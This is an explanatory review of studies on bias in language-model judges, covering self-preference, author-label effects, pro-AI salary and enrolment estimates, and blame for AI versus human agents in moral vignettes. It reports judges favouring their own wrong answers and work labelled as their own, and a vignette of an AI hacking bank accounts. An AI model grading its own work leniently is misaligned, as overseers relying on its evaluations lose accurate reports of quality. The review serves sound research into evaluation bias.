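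Even where researchers can measure perplexity, it may not fully explain a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge compare answers in different languages and found that its choices correlated only weakly with the difference in perplexity, at about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. This bias concerned language, but it shows that a judge can treat texts differently even when they are equally familiar to it.

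To separate familiarity from recognition, researchers would need texts that the judge finds equally predictable, some written by the judge and some by others. The judge should favour the texts it identifies as its own if recognition matters, but treat them all alike if familiarity is the whole explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came close to this test. They gave models a checklist of criteria to mark as met or not met, and counted how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the work had failed it. They divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for work from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

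Familiarity did not remove the preference, since the ratio was 1.48 among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable. Recognition made a larger difference, with a ratio of 1.88 when judges correctly identified their own program and 0.72 when they failed to. These figures cover nine models that anyone can download, because the perplexity test requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

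This is better evidence for recognition than the correlation from fine-tuning, but a judge's own programs may still be more predictable than the others within the same quarter. The programs a judge recognises may also differ from those it does not, for instance by being longer, and longer programs are harder to check. The ratio did rise with length. A stronger test would compare programs matched individually on both length and perplexity.

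### Deserved and harmful self-preference

A judge's preference for its own answer is deserved when that answer is the correct one, and harmful when only the opponent's is correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* measured both kinds using competition mathematics, general-knowledge questions and short programs. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

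Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. Most of their self-preference was justified. In mathematics, when exactly one answer in a pair was correct and the judge picked its own, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time and the largest Llama model was right 95.2% of the time.

The harmful rate is how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the opponent's is right. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 86% in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge.

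A judge can have both a high share of deserved choices and a high harmful rate because the two percentages have different denominators. A strong model gives few wrong answers, but it may choose most of them when judging. Its harmful rate therefore rests on few cases. In Roytburg and colleagues' reproduction of the mathematics experiment, there were 20 wrong answers to test for Qwen2.5-72B and 144 for the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B.

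When answers can be checked as right or wrong, there is no dispute about their quality, but it is still unclear why a judge picks its own wrong answer. A model that misunderstood a question will often make the same mistake when it judges the answers, and would then prefer the wrong answer whoever wrote it.

### Separating bias from unreliable judgment

An unreliable judge can appear to favour its own work even when it has no such preference. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarise 100 articles, and GPT-4's summary is better for 80 of them. GPT-4 always picks the better summary, so it picks its own 80 times. GPT-3.5 cannot tell which is better and picks at random, so it picks its own about 50 times. Together they pick their own summaries about 130 times, whereas two reliable and fair judges would do so 100 times.

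Panickssery and colleagues treated a total above 100% as evidence of self-preference that could be found without human ratings, but in this example the excess comes entirely from GPT-3.5's unreliability. GPT-3.5 also has a harmful rate of 50%, because it picks its own summary in 40 of the 80 cases where that summary is worse. If researchers replaced those 80 summaries with equally poor ones by another model, GPT-3.5 would still pick 40 of them.

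Roytburg and colleagues make this replacement in real experiments, and they measure

excess = probability of picking the judge's own losing answer − probability of picking the other model's losing answer

Both answers lost to the same opponent on the same question, so a judge that is only guessing should have an excess of zero. Across 37,448 comparisons, the self-preference measured with four earlier designs fell by an average of 89.6%. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

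The 89.6% figure can make self-preference seem rarer than it is, because it is a share of all the probability that judges gave to their own losing answers, including the mistakes that even a fair judge would make on hard questions. Individual models also differed widely from the average. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65%, which was 23 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, the difference was 19 points. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 13 points less than it gave to those of other models.

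The type of task also mattered. In mathematics, nearly all of the average effect disappeared, while about a third remained on questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points in mathematics.

An error that affects both a model's answers and its judgments could still produce an excess. If a judge mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia, it will prefer its own answer of "Sydney" to another model's wrong answer of "Melbourne". Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacement answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar, though less precise, so a judge's agreement with its own conclusion probably does not explain all of its excess. The replacement answers do not control for recognition or familiar wording, so the excess could still come from either.

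The method reversed the result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used. Both models gave their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less probability than losing summaries by other models. However, two summaries can lose to the same opponent and still differ in quality. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1, and may have been better. The result also depends on the judgment of GPT-5, which decided which summaries had lost. The reversal casts doubt on the original measurement of self-preference but does not show that GPT-4 was biased against itself.

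### Checklists with objective answers

Precise criteria might leave less room for self-preference than an overall choice between two answers. Pombal and colleagues tested this with checklists that a computer could verify item by item. One set contained instructions such as a ban on commas. In another, judges decided whether a program passed each of several tests. Twelve models wrote and graded the work.

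On the simple instructions, most judges were somewhat more likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, but only two of the ratios were statistically distinguishable from 1. On the programs, some judges showed a much larger effect. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B (an OpenAI model that anyone can download) and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 235B had ratios slightly below 1.

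GPT-5's ratio needs careful interpretation because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts on programs correct. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a gap of 19 percentage points and a ratio of 20. If it passed 30% and 49%, the gap would be the same, but the ratio would be only 1.6. Ratios therefore exaggerate the differences between accurate and inaccurate judges.

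GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot. To check, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve models had graded them. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still almost 14, while GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1. Difficulty therefore seems to explain little of GPT-5's result. It may explain much of GPT-oss-120B's, although that model's ratio remained well above 1 for easier programs.

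This control does not account for a judge's blind spots. A model that misreads a programming problem may write a faulty program, then miss the fault because it misreads the problem again. If GPT-5 did this, the fault would be hard for it to see but easy for other judges, so the grouping would not count it as hard. GPT-oss-120B was more generous to GPT-5's failed programs than to its own, which fits shared blind spots (or a bias toward related models) better than recognition of its own work. Having judges score other models' programs with the same faults would help to separate these explanations.

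On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that often require judgment, self-preference was large enough to change a ranking. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to how it treated other models, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. But the two larger Gemma models marked themselves down slightly, and Llama 4 Maverick's adjustment was close to zero. Because there was no answer key, the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the reference. The vote included a model from each judge's own family, which probably made the measured bias smaller. When the researchers removed OpenAI's model from the vote, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

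On the simple instructions, judges showed considerably less self-preference when they used checklists than when they compared two answers directly. Asking a judge for a single overall score reduced self-preference about as much.

### Whether stronger judges are fairer

These studies seem to conflict on whether more capable judges favour themselves less. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found higher rates of harmful self-preference among stronger models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports less self-preference in larger models, measured by how far a judge's score for its own answers exceeds the score from independent reference judgments.

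Both findings can be true of the same models. Suppose a strong judge and a weak judge each see 100 pairs containing one of their own answers and one other answer, and exactly one answer in each pair is right. The strong judge's own answer is right in 96 pairs. It picks its own answer in 93 of those, and in 3 of the 4 pairs where its answer is wrong. The weak judge's own answer is right in 50 pairs. It picks its own answer in 40 of those, and in 25 of the 50 pairs where its answer is wrong.

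| Measure | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of picks for its own answer that are right | 97% | 62% |
| Harmful rate | 75% | 50% |
| Picks for its own answer minus times it was right | 0 | +15 |

The strong judge has the higher harmful rate but no net bias. Net bias matters most in a ranking of models, because it determines how far the judge inflates its own position. The harmful rate matters more when a model must catch its own mistakes.

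Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its preference for its own answers. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. The researchers counted how often a model picked its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs of answers by other models.

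Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in both orders 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Both models could easily tell good answers from bad ones. Of the 13 models that identified the clearly better answer in at least 80% of test pairs, six had a bias above +0.08, four had a bias below −0.08 and three fell in between.

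The baseline cannot remove a judge's general taste in style under Yang and colleagues' formula, although they say it does. The formula counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, one of those two counts is a success, whatever the judge likes about the answer. The baseline is therefore always half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently, which corrects for position bias but not for taste.

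If a judge rates bullet points highly and uses them in all its answers, while most other models do not, it will usually pick its own answers. It will appear to favour itself, even though it would rate any other writer's bullet points just as highly. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could mean that it marks down some feature of its own style, or that GPT-5 and Gemini rate its answers more highly than it does. Żatuchin's method of subtracting each writer's general appeal would help to separate these possibilities.

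The "equally good" answers may also differ in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the difference the researchers allowed between two answers in a pair. On difficult cases, human experts agreed 79.8% of the time with the automated decision about whether two answers were equally good.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Yang and colleagues report an overall bias of +0.12 for the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, but biases of +0.34 to +0.54 on the three kinds of task that make up 86% of the questions. The study is good evidence that capable judges can favour or disfavour their own answers when comparing them with others', but weaker evidence about which models do so because the answers are their own.

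Pombal and colleagues' results are just as uneven. GPT-5 had a high ratio on both programs and medical conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 on programs but slightly below 1 on medical conversations. A model's general ability therefore doesn't reliably predict its fairness, and results from one kind of task may not apply to another.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The studies' results also conflict on whether judges become fairer when they reason before giving a verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* compared judges that answered immediately, judges that reasoned step by step and judges trained to reason at length. On mathematics and general knowledge, the harmful rate fell with more reasoning. The judges that reasoned at length were versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, so some of their improvement may have come from that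 training.

After correcting for unreliable judgment, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects. On mathematics, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess from −3 to 18 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 9 to 19, while Llama 3.1 8B's stayed below zero. Yang and colleagues found that asking a judge for an explanation before its verdict sometimes slightly increased its bias.

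A structured comparison worked better. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five won. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. LongCat's bias fell by 70%, so the other three improved much less on average.

In the checklist experiments, more reasoning made judges more accurate but did not reduce their self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 84% of the simple instructions correctly with its default setting and 92% with high reasoning effort, while its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low effort and 1.60 with high effort, a difference well within the margin of error.

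Different definitions can explain part of this conflict. Suppose a judge without reasoning wrongly passes 20% of failures by any model, including itself. With reasoning, it passes 8% of other models' failures and 12% of its own. Its harmful rate on its own failures falls from 20% to 12%, but its excess over the rate for other models rises from zero to 4 points, and the ratio of the two rates rises from 1 to 1.5. Reasoning makes this judge better at catching every model's mistakes, including its own, but less suitable for ranking itself against other models.

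## Experiments that change only the author label

Studies of self-preference compare different texts, so quality or familiar wording can always explain part of a judge's choice. Experiments on label effects avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the author named in the prompt.

When a judge chooses between a human text and an AI text, researchers can swap the two labels and calculate

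label effect = share choosing the AI text with swapped labels − share choosing it with correct labels

Suppose a judge picks the AI text in 40 of 100 pairs when the labels are correct and in 60 when they are swapped. The label effect is 20 points in favour of the text labelled human. A better AI text would raise both shares, so its quality largely cancels out of the difference between them.

A third test, without labels, shows how far each set of labels moves the judge from its usual choice. It can't show whether the judge rewards the human label or penalises the AI label, because every labelled pair contains both. To separate these effects, researchers need to have the judge score one text at a time.

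### People and models judging the same rewrites

*The human-authorship halo* used this design with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story, about a man on a bus, in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of the retellings in English translation. They had GPT-4 rewrite the book's plain opening version in the same 30 styles, giving it only the story and a brief instruction, such as to make it science fiction. For each style, judges saw both versions and chose the one that captured it better.

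The judges were 556 people and 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each person compared five pairs. About a third of the people saw no labels, a third saw correct labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and the rest saw the same labels swapped. The models judged all 30 pairs in all three conditions. In a second experiment, 14 models both wrote and judged the AI versions. The table shows how often each group chose the AI text.

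| Labels | People | 13 models | 14 models (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Label effect (points) | 13.7 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

Both people and the 13 models favoured writing labelled as human, but the label effect was 2.5 times as large in the models, and each model had a larger effect than the human average. The Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' headline, *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025), is misleading because, without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions and the models had no clear preference.

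The original labels differ in more than whether the author is human, since one names a celebrated writer and the other uses the word "generated". A judge can also tell from Queneau's name which version is the original, and might reasonably treat it as the standard for the style. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on models, using two other pairs of labels. With "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", models chose the AI text 41.0% of the time when the labels were correct and 60.6% when they were swapped. With "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the figures were 39.6% and 62.7%.

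The researchers call these effects of 19.6 and 23.1 points comparable to the original 34.3-point effect, but they are only 57% and 67% as large. Queneau's name and the original wording probably account for a third or more of the original effect. People saw only the original labels, so it is unclear whether models would still be 2.5 times as sensitive as people if both saw neutral labels.

### How the stated reasons changed

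Models in the second experiment also wrote a short explanation after each choice. In 5,846 cases, the same model discussed the same two texts both with correct labels and with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of these cases. Since the net label effect was 25.8 points, about nine in ten of the changes must have favoured the text with the human label.

The explanations changed along with the choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction version, such as "astrohelicoptering", when the version was labelled as human-written, but criticised them as excessive when it was labelled as AI-written. When both explanations discussed whether a text followed a formal rule, the argument switched sides 30% of the time, compared with 9% when both discussed clarity. Because the models chose first and explained afterwards, their explanations may not reveal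 what caused the choice.

One style required avoiding the letter "e", a rule that anyone could check. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times and the human version never did. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when it had the AI label and in 23 of 36 when it had the human label. People chose it in 12 of 31 cases with the AI label and in 6 of 33 with the human label.

The models may have missed the fault rather than excused it, so this result may not show leniency toward human authors. GPT-4o Mini praised the text for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'", and language models are poor at tasks involving individual letters. A model that can't detect a fault has less to go on besides the label. The numbers for this style are also small.

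The researchers suggest that models learned to devalue AI writing from human texts that criticise it and from training that treats human judgment as the standard. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested whether judges treat their own work differently from another model's, which human and AI labels alone cannot show. It used ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove writing style, the researchers had the models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Each model picked 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and did this 30 times.

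The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, whether its parts depended on one another and whether it made a story worth telling.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models' selections scored highly with nearly all the judges, so much of this difference reflected quality. The researchers adjusted for quality and for each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores. Self-preference was then 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed self-preference to vary between judges.

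For the label experiment, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection separately, once with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and once with a prompt that attributed it to "another language model". The average scores were almost the same whichever model had actually made the selection.

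| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

To separate the label from the source, the researchers fitted a statistical model that amounts to

score = 4.48 + 0.43 (if labelled as the judge's own) + 0.02 (if really its own) − 0.01 (if both) + judge's severity + selection's quality

For a judge's own selection with the correct label, the first four terms give 4.48 + 0.43 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 4.92. Only the 0.43 for the label was statistically distinguishable from zero.

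As the researchers say, the tiny effect of the true source is a check that the matching worked. It is not separate evidence against self-preference. If a judge had inflated the scores of its own selections, the matching would have paired them with better selections by other models, and the scores would still have been equal.

The 0.43 points came from both increases and decreases relative to the earlier unlabelled scores. Six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made only the first change, GPT-5.5 made only the second, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label. In total, eight of the ten judges lowered their scores when told that another model had made the selection.

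The effect was smaller in a second test, which used 90 research proposals written by the ten models. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story selections. The label also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12 points.

These prompts named no model, because a model's name carries a reputation that could also affect the scores. In an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) with three commercial models as judges, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, but both may only have been responding to the names' reputations.

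### A name in the filename

In practice, even a filename may indicate authorship to a judge. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested this with three recent judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. He used four documents that he had written without AI and never put online: a piece on junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment, an economics exam answer and part of an unfinished book.

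Each judge scored the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Popov repeated every combination 152 times for each judge, producing 10,944 scores.

Popov publicly registered his hypotheses before collecting the data. He predicted that AI names would lower scores compared with the plain filename and "Sergey". They did for GPT and Gemini, by 0.09 and 0.20 points, but Claude scored files with AI names 0.12 points higher. He also predicted that judges would prefer their own company's model name to rivals' names. Only Gemini did, by 0.05 points, while GPT and Claude scored files with their own names slightly lower.

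Claude appears to prefer AI names because the comparison includes a plain filename, which it scored lower than files with an AI or human name. Popov's estimates allow a direct comparison between AI names and the two human names. The first three columns of figures below, in points, use his own documents. The last column gives the same AI–human difference from a second study, in which the judges scored texts by AI models.

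| Judge | Human names vs plain filename | AI names vs plain filename | AI vs human names | AI vs human names on AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.22 | +0.25 | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.06 | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.13 |

For the second study, Popov had three models, one from each judge's company, write texts on 30 topics, from the economics of money to a parking appeal. He added "Catherine" as a third human name and collected 25,920 scores. All three judges gave lower scores to texts under AI names than to texts under human names, as he had predicted in his preregistration.

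Self-preference was less uniform. Gemini scored texts by its own company's model 0.16 points higher when they carried its own name than when they carried its rivals' names. The difference was only 0.02 points for GPT and was not distinguishable from zero for Claude. With the plain filename, Gemini scored its own company's texts 0.55 points higher than expected and GPT scored its own 0.34 higher, but Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. Like Żatuchin, Popov calculated the expected scores from each judge's severity and each writer's general appeal. With only three judges, though, the estimate of a writer's appeal depends on two rival judges.

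The effect of the label differs widely between documents, which the averages do not show. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but scored the book extract 0.56 points lower. In the second study, the part of the label effect common to all texts accounted for 64% of the variation due to labels in GPT, 63% in Gemini and only 18% in Claude. An audit that used one or two documents could therefore find that Claude strongly favours its own name or strongly disfavours it.

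How the judge receives the filename may also matter. Popov put the filename in the prompt text because the service he used to reach the models removed the names of uploaded files. In one small check on the exam answer, adding Claude's name in the prompt raised the average score Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude opened the document as a file, in a different set-up, the name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49.

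A penalty of about 0.12 points out of 10 can be consistent with a 34-percentage-point shift in choices between literary passages. A small change in scores can reverse many choices when two texts are almost equally good, and the literary judges had split almost evenly without labels. The literary prompts also directly contrasted a human label with an AI one, which probably drew more attention to authorship than a filename does.

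### Favouring AI as a subject

A model might also favour AI as a field to study, work in or invest in. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 11 models.

First, Trabelsi and colleagues asked for five ranked recommendations on investments, subjects to study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, with an average rank of 1.2 when it did. It appeared in nearly every list about study or start-ups, but in only 41% of those about investments. There is no correct rate at which to recommend AI, so they treat this as a measure of prominence rather than bias. They also asked for the best or most promising options at present, which may have encouraged fashionable answers.

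The salary experiment had a better benchmark. It used 2,004 job records from the US Department of Labor, half for AI jobs and half for other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year. The models overestimated the standard pay for AI jobs by 11.0% and for the other jobs by 3.5%. The difference was 7.5 percentage points overall and was positive in all 11 models.

The researchers then took 495 pairs of these jobs and swapped their titles, leaving the other details in the prompt unchanged. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. Some increase is reasonable, because the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7% more. Adjusting for that leaves an excess of about 7.3% (1.102 ÷ 1.027 ≈ 1.073). Other differences between the titles could have contributed to the excess, since the experiment replaced the whole title, not just a word such as "AI".

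In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a university or college programme had awarded in a year. Trabelsi and colleagues compared 304 annual records of AI programmes with 304 from similar computing programmes. They divided each estimate by the true count, after adding one to both numbers because many programmes had awarded none. An estimate of 9 for a programme that awarded 4 gives a ratio of 10 ÷ 5, or 2. After adjustments, this ratio was 28% higher for AI programmes, with a 95% interval from 13% to 46%. The gap was 39% when the comparison included only computer science programmes, so a general bias towards computing doesn't explain the result.

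These claims concern the value of AI as a subject rather than its merit as an author. The higher salary estimates would benefit people with AI jobs, and a model could overestimate those salaries while rating AI-written fiction poorly. Job titles also help predict pay, so only the part of the estimated pay gap that exceeds the true gap counts as bias. Public excitement about AI in the training data could produce that excess even if the model doesn't favour AI systems.

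### Why a judge can prefer AI text and penalise its label

A judge can prefer AI text when it is unlabelled and still mark it down when it is labelled, because wording and labels can affect the score separately. Suppose that, without labels, a judge gives an AI letter 7.4 out of 10 because of its polish and a human letter 7.0. If an AI label subtracts 0.3 points and a human label adds 0.3, the human letter wins by 7.3 to 7.1 when both are labelled correctly. If the labels are swapped, the AI letter wins by 7.7 to 6.7.

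The 14 models in the second literary experiment followed this pattern on average. They chose AI texts slightly more than half the time when the texts were unlabelled, but much less often when they were correctly labelled. Two of Popov's judges, Gemini and GPT, behaved similarly. They favoured text by their own company's model when the filename gave no author, but gave lower scores to text under AI names than to text under human names.

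Models do not always prefer unlabelled AI text either. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave physics essays by people and by AI almost identical average marks, 66.2 and 66.4. The AI markers gave the AI essays lower marks in nearly all conditions. The strong preference for AI-written product descriptions that Laurito and colleagues found in models may therefore not extend to other kinds of writing.

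These results are hard to explain by loyalty to AI as a group. The literary judges and, in most tests, Popov's judges scored a text lower when told that an AI wrote it, whereas loyalty would predict a higher score. Eight of ten judges also scored work attributed to "another language model" lower than work with no label. The generous scores for "your own selection" suggest that judges favour work presented as their own, which is different from favouring other models.

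Group loyalty could still exist without showing up in these experiments. Developers train models to be modest about AI, and mentioning authorship in the prompt may trigger that modesty, much as people may avoid showing prejudice when they know they are being tested for it. In that case, choices made without labels would reveal more about a judge's preferences than choices made with them.

To test this, researchers could have a judge rate unlabelled texts of similar quality and style, then ask it in a separate conversation which ones an AI wrote. A judge with a hidden loyalty to AI should have given higher ratings to the texts it identifies as AI-written, including human texts it misidentifies. If the judge responds only to wording, its guesses about authorship should not help predict its ratings once style is held constant.

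## Moral judgments of the same act by an AI and by a human

A judge that marks down AI-written prose might still excuse an AI agent that lies or leaks a document. Researchers can test this with a method from moral psychology, in which people read a vignette (a short fictional case) and rate how much blame someone in it deserves. The researchers would write two versions that differ only in whether the actor is a person or an AI, and show each judge one of them.

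As with marks for written work, they would then subtract the human raters' gap between AI and human from the model's. The result is a double difference:

double difference = (model's blame for the AI − model's blame for the human) − (people's blame for the AI − people's blame for the human)

A negative result means that the model favours the AI over the human more than people do. Suppose people give an employee who leaks customer data 8 points of blame out of 10 and an AI agent that does the same 7, while a model gives the employee 6 and the AI 5. Both of the model's scores are two points lower than people's, so the double difference is zero. If the model gave the AI 3 points instead of 5, the double difference would be −2.

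### Blame for driverless cars

In the work closest to this test, *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge crashes by human and machine drivers in three studies. They collected the models' answers in 2023.

The first study repeated an experiment that Liu and Du published in 2022. In that experiment, 325 Chinese participants read a news report about a car whose human driver and automated driving system shared control. One of the two caused a crash that killed a pedestrian, and participants rated the blame from 1 to 10. Chu and colleagues put the same report and questions to ChatGPT in Chinese, aiming for 90 separate conversations per version with each model.

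GPT-4 gave the machine 9.01 points of blame and the human driver 8.30, a gap of 0.71. People gave them 7.92 and 7.42, a gap of 0.50. GPT-4's gap was 0.21 points larger, but the published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.45 points either way on that difference, so the two gaps may not differ. GPT-3.5 showed no significant gap between the two drivers.

Dividing each gap by the spread of the ratings gives a standardised gap of 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for people. GPT-4's is almost four times as large mostly because its answers varied much less than people's.

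The participants and models also rated how far the driver or machine had caused the death. On this question the double difference was −0.27, but this may not mean that GPT-4 was milder toward the machine than people were, because the scale left no room for it to appear harsher. GPT-4 gave the human driver 9.32 out of 10, so even if it had given the machine a 10 every time, its gap would have been 0.68, the same as people's.

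Because the models might have seen the earlier vignettes in their training data, the researchers wrote a new one for their third study. In it, a car suddenly changes lane, and either a supermarket's delivery driver or a fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. This time the researchers recruited 259 Chinese participants and collected the human and model ratings together.

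| Study and judge | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human | Gap | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, people | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | |
| First study, GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| Third study, people | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | |
| Third study, GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | +1.43 |
| Third study, GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | −0.46 |

GPT-4's double difference of 1.43 points is well outside its margin of error of about 0.7, while GPT-3.5's is within it. Chu and colleagues describe GPT-4's pattern as a bias against machines. But GPT-4 blamed the machine almost exactly as much as people did, and the extra gap arose because it blamed the human driver 1.44 points less than they did. That looks more like leniency toward an unlucky driver than bias against machines, though the double difference alone can't distinguish the two.

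The second study used four crashes caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree, which Hidalgo and colleagues had earlier presented to American participants. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's, each by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models tended to rate the car as less responsible than the human driver (GPT-3.5 in all four crashes, GPT-4 in two), whereas the Americans had rated it as more responsible. Chu and colleagues could not obtain the American data, so the size of the double difference is unknown, but for GPT-3.5, at least, it would be negative for responsibility.

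The wording of the questions may explain why the models held the machine more responsible in one study and less in another. In the first and third studies, the researchers asked about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. In the second they asked about the car alone, and the models often explained that its developers and operators should share the responsibility. Some of the extra blame GPT-4 assigned in the other two studies may therefore have been for the company. The questions about the human driver didn't pair him with a company, such as the supermarket that employed him, so the two versions differed in more than the actor.

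These results are good evidence that GPT-4 did not judge driverless cars leniently in 2023, but weak evidence about how current models judge AI agents. Nobody in the vignettes lied or deliberately broke a rule. A driverless car is also not a language model, so a model that favoured systems like itself might not favour one.

### How people judge machines

The gap between people's judgments of humans and of machines, which the double difference subtracts, also varies from case to case. Even within traffic accidents, the direction of the gap depends on the comparison, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested, but Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when the two shared a car and both made a mistake.

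In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 Americans read about "Jarvis", who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater near a farm. Jarvis was described as an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The type of agent did not significantly affect how wrong participants considered the action, but it did affect blame. According to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the robot received less blame than the employee or the company.

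Comparing an AI and a human in the same story can mislead, because the two usually play different roles. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people read about a user who tells an AI to make money, which the AI does by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The AI had committed the crime, which could explain its higher score. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human. The table compares the blame for each role.

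| Role | AI | Human | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an order to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 | −40 |
| Is told to make money and chooses to hack | 74 | 94 | −20 |
| Orders the hack | 57 | 87 | −29 |
| Only asks for money | 26 | 50 | −24 |

In all four roles, people blamed the AI much less than a human who did the same thing. A model that gave the AI 20 points less blame for choosing to hack would match human opinion and have a double difference of zero, while a model that blamed the AI and the human equally would have a double difference of +20 and seem biased against AI. Researchers should also report the model's own gap, since people's leniency toward the AI may be a mistake.

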